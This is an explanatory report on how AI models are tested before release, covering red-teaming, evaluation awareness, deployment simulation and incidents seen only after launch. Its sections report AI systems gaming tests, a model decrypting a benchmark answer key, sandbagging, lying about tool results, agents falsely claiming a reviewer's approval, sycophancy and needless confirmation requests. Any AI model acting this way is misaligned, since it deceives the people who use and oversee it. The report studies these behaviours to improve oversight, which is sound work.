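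Outside developers can also widen the gap between a model's tested and actual abilities after release. In late 2024, the best scaffolding they built raised the average success rate on a public software engineering test by almost 40 per cent over the strongest model with basic scaffolding. In the institute's data, a new model with basic scaffolding didn't match the previous generation's best agent. The institute's latest results show the difference shrinking, though it can't say whether that trend will last. A developer that tests a model only with basic scaffolding may therefore underestimate what its customers will be able to do with the model within months.

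Testers often treat a capability score as a lower bound on a model's ability, since the model must be able to do the tasks it completed. That holds only if the model did them as intended. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability tests. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, its score overstates its hacking skill, although a tendency to cheat is worrying for other reasons.

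Automated auditors can help find such cases. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the records of five runs in which AI agents were known to have cheated, and all three reliably detected the conspicuous cheating. They also agreed that 40 other runs were clean. But five is a small sample, and an auditor that catches only 55 per cent of cheats would still catch all five about one time in 20.

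### How long safeguards hold

Red-teamers can test a model's safeguards by measuring how long it takes them to get forbidden help from it. A jailbreak is a way past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute compared the protection against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first, using a weakness that was already public. Finding one for the second took more than seven hours and required a new method. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck may account for part of the difference. The need for a new method is further evidence that the protection had improved.

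Some other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely known methods, and the institute often found it much easier to get harmful help on subjects other than biology. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

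Testing has also led to repairs. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But the number found is hard to interpret on its own, because it rises when safeguards are worse or testers are better.

Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold.

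If each attack had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. A refusal rate can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. The 59 per cent figure isn't a forecast for the whole system, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also has filters outside the model and can ban suspicious accounts. OpenAI also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks, which are the more informative test.

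Developers and attackers may also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. For the next version, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That doesn't rule out less serious ones, and how reassuring it is depends on how the company defines critical severity and how hard the testers tried.

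Hours of expert effort are easier to compare, but they don't directly show how safe a model is in use. The institute's experts are more skilled than most attackers, and when they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them access to parts of the system that outsiders can't see. Most people would need much longer to find a weakness, but a popular model has far more people trying than any institute employs.

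### From test scores to laboratory work

A model that can answer difficult biology questions may still not be much help to someone doing lab work. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give some people access to the model, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The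 trial used a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

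The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. The trial therefore does not prove that the models gave no help.

Other measures suggest that the AI models gave some help. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who succeeded in the AI group also did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of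 this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The participants' experience helps explain why high test scores didn't lead to more finished work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. An elicitation gap can therefore also arise because users don't know how to use a model well.

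In a written test, the UK AI Security Institute found that novices who used frontier models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in success rates when success is common. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54 per cent of the AI group would have. That would still be a large effect, but writing a plan is only the beginning of the work. Such a result shows a real reduction in the skill an attacker needs, but a company that treated it as a measure of the ability to build a weapon would overestimate the danger.

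The laboratory trial is also out of date as a guide to current models. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it six months later. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A release decision usually can't wait for an eight-week trial and its analysis, so companies have to rely on quicker tests whose connection to real laboratory work is uncertain. Repeating the trial with newer models would at least show whether that connection is changing.

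### Planted flaws and natural ones

Error seeding works only if testers are equally good at finding planted and natural bugs. In the example, testers found 80 per cent of the 50 planted bugs and 20 natural ones, which left an estimated five natural bugs undiscovered. If natural bugs were half as easy to find, the same results would mean that testers had found only 40 per cent of them and that 30 remained.

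In language models, planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that develops gradually throughout training. Planted flaws also tend to be ones that researchers have already thought of, so testers may think of them too.

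Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to underperform directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag by itself might reveal its plan in its reasoning, but it might also adapt when testers tried to draw out its ability. The contest resembles a dishonest developer trying to fool an inspector more than an honest developer who doesn't know what its model has learned.

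Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting each flaw in several ways, as AuditBench did, and by checking whether auditors also find flaws that arose naturally. For instance, a company could rerun an old audit on a model whose flaws users have since exposed, with an auditor that has never seen those users' reports. This would only test the audit on natural flaws that someone eventually noticed.

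## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Even if an auditor catches every fault that appears in a test, the result helps with a release decision only if the model behaves the same way in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

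The term "evaluation awareness" covers several things that are easily confused. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, but not think about whether it is being tested while it works. It may note in its reasoning that it is probably in a test and carry on as before. Or it may behave differently without mentioning the test. The test result is misleading only if the model's behaviour changes, and this change is the hardest part to measure.

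### Recognising a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench*. People did better overall in the original study, with a baseline score of 0.92.

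Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models, several of them newer, and 746 transcripts, including tests that companies now use in their system cards. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, though they are not directly comparable with Needham's 0.83 because the transcripts differ. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

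The wording of the question affects the score. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, some scores rose by up to 0.08. A low score may therefore reflect only poorly worded questions, just as a low capability score may reflect weak elicitation.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether a task is a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while doing the task. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it without being asked. That assumes the model answers honestly, but a model could pretend not to know, and Li and colleagues say nobody has checked for that.

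Disguising tests better would help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many of the dangers testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't give to models yet. A model given such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files and tools look.

### Mentioning the test

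Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Li and colleagues cite findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

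High rates of evaluation awareness have already left developers with less evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case from an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

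A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, to find a pattern of activity that differed between the two. The pattern also distinguished real conversations from benchmark questions, with a score above 0.7 in every model. But it barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation was always below 0.19, and for most of the models a random pattern did about as well.

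Their experiment also shows how much the measured rate depends on the grader's instructions. On a cautious four-point scale, the grader gave zero to at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. When the researchers had the answers rescored from 0 to 100, between 57 and 67 per cent of those from the fully trained Olmo models scored above zero. Two companies that report rates of stated awareness may therefore be measuring very different things.

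Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models that had been trained to add type hints, short labels in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. A gap of 7 per cent between test-like and ordinary tasks remained in their main model, and one of 65 per cent in a smaller model. Because the models had been trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, but it doesn't show how common this is.

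Anthropic now tries to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that threshold, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

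cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of audits, and awareness prevents all misbehaviour in 43 per cent of them. The misbehaviour must then all come from the other 57 per cent, where the rate is about 1.8 per cent. A developer could live with a correction of that size. But if the model is most likely to notice the test in exactly the situations that would tempt it most, the true rate could be many times higher.

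### Behaving differently

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether recognising a test causes a model to behave better. They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The training also made the model mention tests more often in its reasoning, so the researchers altered that reasoning to see whether it affected behaviour. The model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, although nobody knows how much.

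They also found that evaluation awareness rose sharply after training aimed purely at capability, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by keeping alignment tests out of the training.

The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the idea that awareness of being tested had been holding the misbehaviour back, though suppressing the features may also have affected the model in other ways.

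Later work is less consistent. Heidari and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had little effect on openly available reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. OpenAI accepts that awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests. The size of the effect probably has to be measured separately for each model and test.

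Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they compared behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in real use. In both settings, an agent on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do.

Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in one direction if the stated purpose was true and in the opposite direction if it was false. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a barrier that it would respect in real use. OpenAI has started to track this gap. That is sensible, because a developer that knows only that its model recognises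 tests can't tell whether the model behaves better or worse in them than in real use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that fits this finding. peralice took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The added line revealed roughly what the test measured, as well as that it was a test. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the benchmark's other traps, but it did cheat on a public programming task whose weaknesses nobody had planted. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a trap that once measured cheating fairly well now understates how much the model cheats.

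A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. On two of its 1,266 questions, the model failed to find the answer honestly, inferred that it was being tested, identified the test and decrypted the answer key. It tried the same thing on 16 more, according to Heidari and colleagues. Two questions hardly affect the score, but a model that did this regularly would appear much better at research than it is.

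### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids many of these problems by not writing test questions at all. The unreleased model answers messages that real users sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
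2. The new model writes the next answer, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new answers for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list of known misbehaviours and fix the instructions for grading each one. A grader, itself a language model, then counts how often each misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
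5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates. They also check whether real use has revealed any important misbehaviour that was missing from the list.

Apart from auditing for new faults, the method doesn't require testers to guess what will go wrong. If one user in 500 asks for tax advice, about one in 500 sampled messages will too. The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to that answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns.

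They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations used the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and misleading conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow the company to learn from their data. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything that reaches the model through other companies' software. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of ChatGPT's use, though a large part, and people with something to hide may well be more common in the conversations that were left out.

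### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose that in January 2026 someone asks ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, whether a museum opens on Mondays. OpenAI samples this message and deletes GPT-5.2's answer. GPT-5.4 gets the same message and searches the web. The search returns an error, but the model replies that, according to the museum's website, the museum opens on Mondays. The grader reads the reply and the model's reasoning, and marks the reply as lying about tools, the category for misstated or invented tool results.

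The museum is an invented example, but the rates here are real. Across the whole sample, the graders marked GPT-5.4's answers this way 198.2 times per 100,000. GPT-5.2's rate in real use had been 65.0 per 100,000, so the forecast was for the fault to become three times as common. OpenAI then graded GPT-5.4's real conversations from 12 to 26 March and found a rate of 206.8 per 100,000. The forecast was 4 per cent too low, whereas assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a figure too low by a factor of 3.2.

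A forecast like this gives a company a reason to retrain a model or delay its release. This one was also among the method's best results. The table shows it beside five others from the same release. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
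| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassing content | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast error was in the last row, for a fault OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation indicated that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as before, or 21 times the forecast rate.

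### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine categories of forbidden content. Across three releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases (92 per cent) and the older tests in seven (54 per cent). When the researchers included the misleading conduct that the older tests don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the larger changes.

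Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods made different predictions in five of them. The simulation was right all five times, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries if the methods were equally good. But three of the five cases concern extremism, where the older tests found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. A test that never finds a fault can't show whether the fault is becoming more common. This is a real weakness of the older tests, but all three cases reflect it, so they aren't independent evidence that the simulation is better.

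For the 14 smaller changes, the older tests were right nine times and the simulation eight, so the simulation's advantage is in spotting large shifts. Large shifts matter most for a release decision, but a company doesn't know beforehand which shifts will be large.

Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some of these faults are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will score well on this measure. Even repeating the last model's rates can produce a high correlation.

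The researchers therefore tested the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 against the assumption that every rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the actual counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

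This result depends heavily on a few common faults, because the scoring gives them the most weight. The simulation would have come out ahead if the scoring had left out the category for stating as true what the model's reasoning treats as false, and it would have lost by much more if the scoring had left out lying about tools. For an average fault in an average release, then, OpenAI could predict the rate about as well by looking up last month's rate as by running the simulation.

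The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. OpenAI publicly registered its first set on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these did not beat either the older tests or the no-change assumption by a statistically significant margin. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any team member looked at the real outcomes. The new forecasts beat the older tests, but the researchers later found mistakes in their comparison figures, and correcting them made the simulation's advantage smaller. They say the final result should not count as confirmation. A manager deciding in early March whether to release the model would have had only the first set of forecasts.

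### Why forecasts went wrong

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated and real answers to its own users had to come from an unrealistic simulation, because the users were the same. Unrealistic simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed that difference.

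That is encouraging, since engineers can repair software. The method's dependence on past conversations is harder to remove, since people use a new model in new ways. The mix of requests also changes over time. For many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the latest conversations. A company most needs a forecast when a new model can do something that none of its predecessors could, but they warn against relying on the method in that case.

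The graders are another weak point, and the check after release doesn't fully test them. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real use, the two rates will still match even though both are too low. To detect deceptive behaviour, the graders rely on reading the model's reasoning, so they would miss deception by a model that kept its intentions out of that reasoning.

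The audit for unknown faults has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later audited a simulation of that release, they found it. This is limited evidence, because it is a single, fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but it could have missed anything rarer than about 3 in 100,000 answers. Catastrophic failures could be far rarer than that, and a simulation, like any finite test, will probably miss failures that are very rare relative to the number of answers it samples.

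Even a poor forecast can make a staged release more useful, because it gives the company a specific number to check during the first stage. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers. If OpenAI had first released GPT-5.4 to a small group that produced only 100,000 answers, its graders would have found about 35 cases, clearly showing that the forecast was wrong. A company could publish its forecasts and widen access only if the real rates stay within, say, three times the forecast.

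### Whether models see through the simulation

Deployment simulation is much less prone to evaluation awareness than traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from every traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

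The researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while working. In alignment tests, the model explicitly considered that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. Metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work, appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of the alignment tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. In the simulated conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

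This is probably the strongest result in the study, because the differences are too large for small measurement flaws to explain. But it concerns a single model, and the simulation used GPT-5.2's own past conversations. In a forecast made before release, the earlier answers come from an older model, which could give the new one a clue that the conversation is simulated. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation affects how real it looks to other models, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. OpenAI uses conversations with closely related models, which should keep the clue faint. The problem would be greater for a company that used a competitor's conversations.

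### Simulating an agent's tools

ChatGPT conversations are easier to test than the work of agents, where faults like those of OpenAI's long-running model arise. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task, and what it does next depends on the replies. OpenAI can't recreate every system as it was at the time, and it can't let an unreleased model act on the live ones, since that could cause the very harm it is trying to forecast.

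Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes a reply that the real system could plausibly have given. They tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff and gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and replies, and read-only access to network services. The original record is useful partly because it includes failures, such as a service that was down, and unexpected failures often provoke misbehaviour.

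They then showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, they also got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

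A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The researchers were also limited to tasks for which they had the complete code. The simulation is likely to be least accurate when a new model takes an approach that its predecessor never tried, because the record of the original task then helps little. The researchers made forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but don't report how accurate they were, so the method has not yet passed the same test for agents that it faced for chat.

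### What outsiders could do with public conversations

The method depends on conversations that only the developer has. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share these conversations with outside evaluators because they are private, so the most informative evidence stays with the companies whose models are being evaluated.

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had given people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. For each of three GPT-5 models, the researchers regenerated the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would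 misbehave more in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for misleading conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

With errors of this size, an outside group couldn't tell whether a fault occurs 10 or 25 times in 100,000 answers, but it could notice if a company's published rate were ten times too low. It could also give the same conversations to models from several companies and compare them, which no single company can do with its private data. The group would still need access to the unreleased model to do any of this before a release. Because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others, though nobody has checked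 this.

WildChat also contains only chat, from a time when few people used agents. Newer collections are starting to include agent sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and others from her colleagues' work at Transluce. In about 2 per cent of sessions an agent seriously overstated its success, and in about 2 per cent it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. These figures describe models already in use, but an outside group could test a new model on the same sessions by stopping each one at a user's message and letting the new model continue, provided that the group could simulate the tools.

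## Failures that appeared only in use

Developers can use past conversations to predict some faults before release, but others have appeared only once people started using a model. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat insulted and threatened some of its first users in long conversations. In response, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns. Developers have since published more detailed accounts of such failures, so outsiders can compare the results of pre-release checks with what users found.

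### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of the company's fixed tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company decided the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease.

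Once released, the new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT praised the hunger of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

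The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let faults in a model's behaviour block a release, even if it can't measure the faults precisely and the A/B test results are good. In some cases, it plans to let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.

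The A/B test measured user approval, which flattery increases, so testing more users would have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

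It is harder to judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with every third update, blocking a release each time would needlessly delay a third of them. But the testers' comments were a good enough reason to have someone read a few hundred of the new model's answers to personal questions, which would have taken an afternoon.

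### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. The company has said little about how it tested the changes it made in July 2025, so it is unclear whether its checks missed the fault or nobody ran any that could have found it. On 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, as Maginative, a technology site, reported. Over the same weekend, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

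Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored outdated instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions made the bot copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

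The posts were public, so anyone on X could notice them. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched off the bot's replies. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. These steps were repairs and added no new tests. Publishing the instructions offers limited protection, since Grok's instructions were already public before the failure.

The cause is also in dispute. The company blamed the instructions, not the model, but Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions and that there was too much "garbage" in the model itself. Both explanations could be partly right, since outdated instructions may have set off behaviour that training had made likely. xAI could prevent a repeat by testing every change to the instructions if they were the main cause, but if the model was, the next one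 needs testing under many different instructions. In either case, privately sending the updated bot a few hundred provocative posts would probably have exposed the fault, because it was so obvious in public.

### Falling answer quality at Anthropic

The faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 were much less obvious. The company had run its usual benchmarks and safety tests. Its engineers also check changes by hand and release them to a small group of users first. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the benchmarks and safety tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Anthropic's model, Claude, often recovers from isolated mistakes.

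Three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. The first, from 5 August, sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misdirected. The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code.

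The third appeared when engineers removed a workaround dating from December 2024, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a flaw in the software for Google's chips. Once it was gone, the software sometimes gave Claude the wrong shortlist of likely next words.

Users noticed first and started complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company reversed the change behind the stray characters after eight days. It took a month to deploy a fix for the misdirected requests and another 12 days to finish installing it on its own services. It then wrote tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would test quality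 continuously on the live servers.

A fault like the first one is hard to see in ratings. Suppose, using invented figures, that users mark 10 per cent of normal answers as bad, and 20 per cent of answers to misdirected requests. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misdirected, the overall share of bad marks rises from 10 to 10.08 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise at the usual significance level, engineers would need about 2.2 million rated answers from before the change and as many from after it. With 16 per cent misdirected, they would need only about 6,000 of each. This helps explain why a small trial group can miss a fault that later affects a great many people. Specific complaints are more useful here, because even one report of a Thai word in an English answer is a clue.

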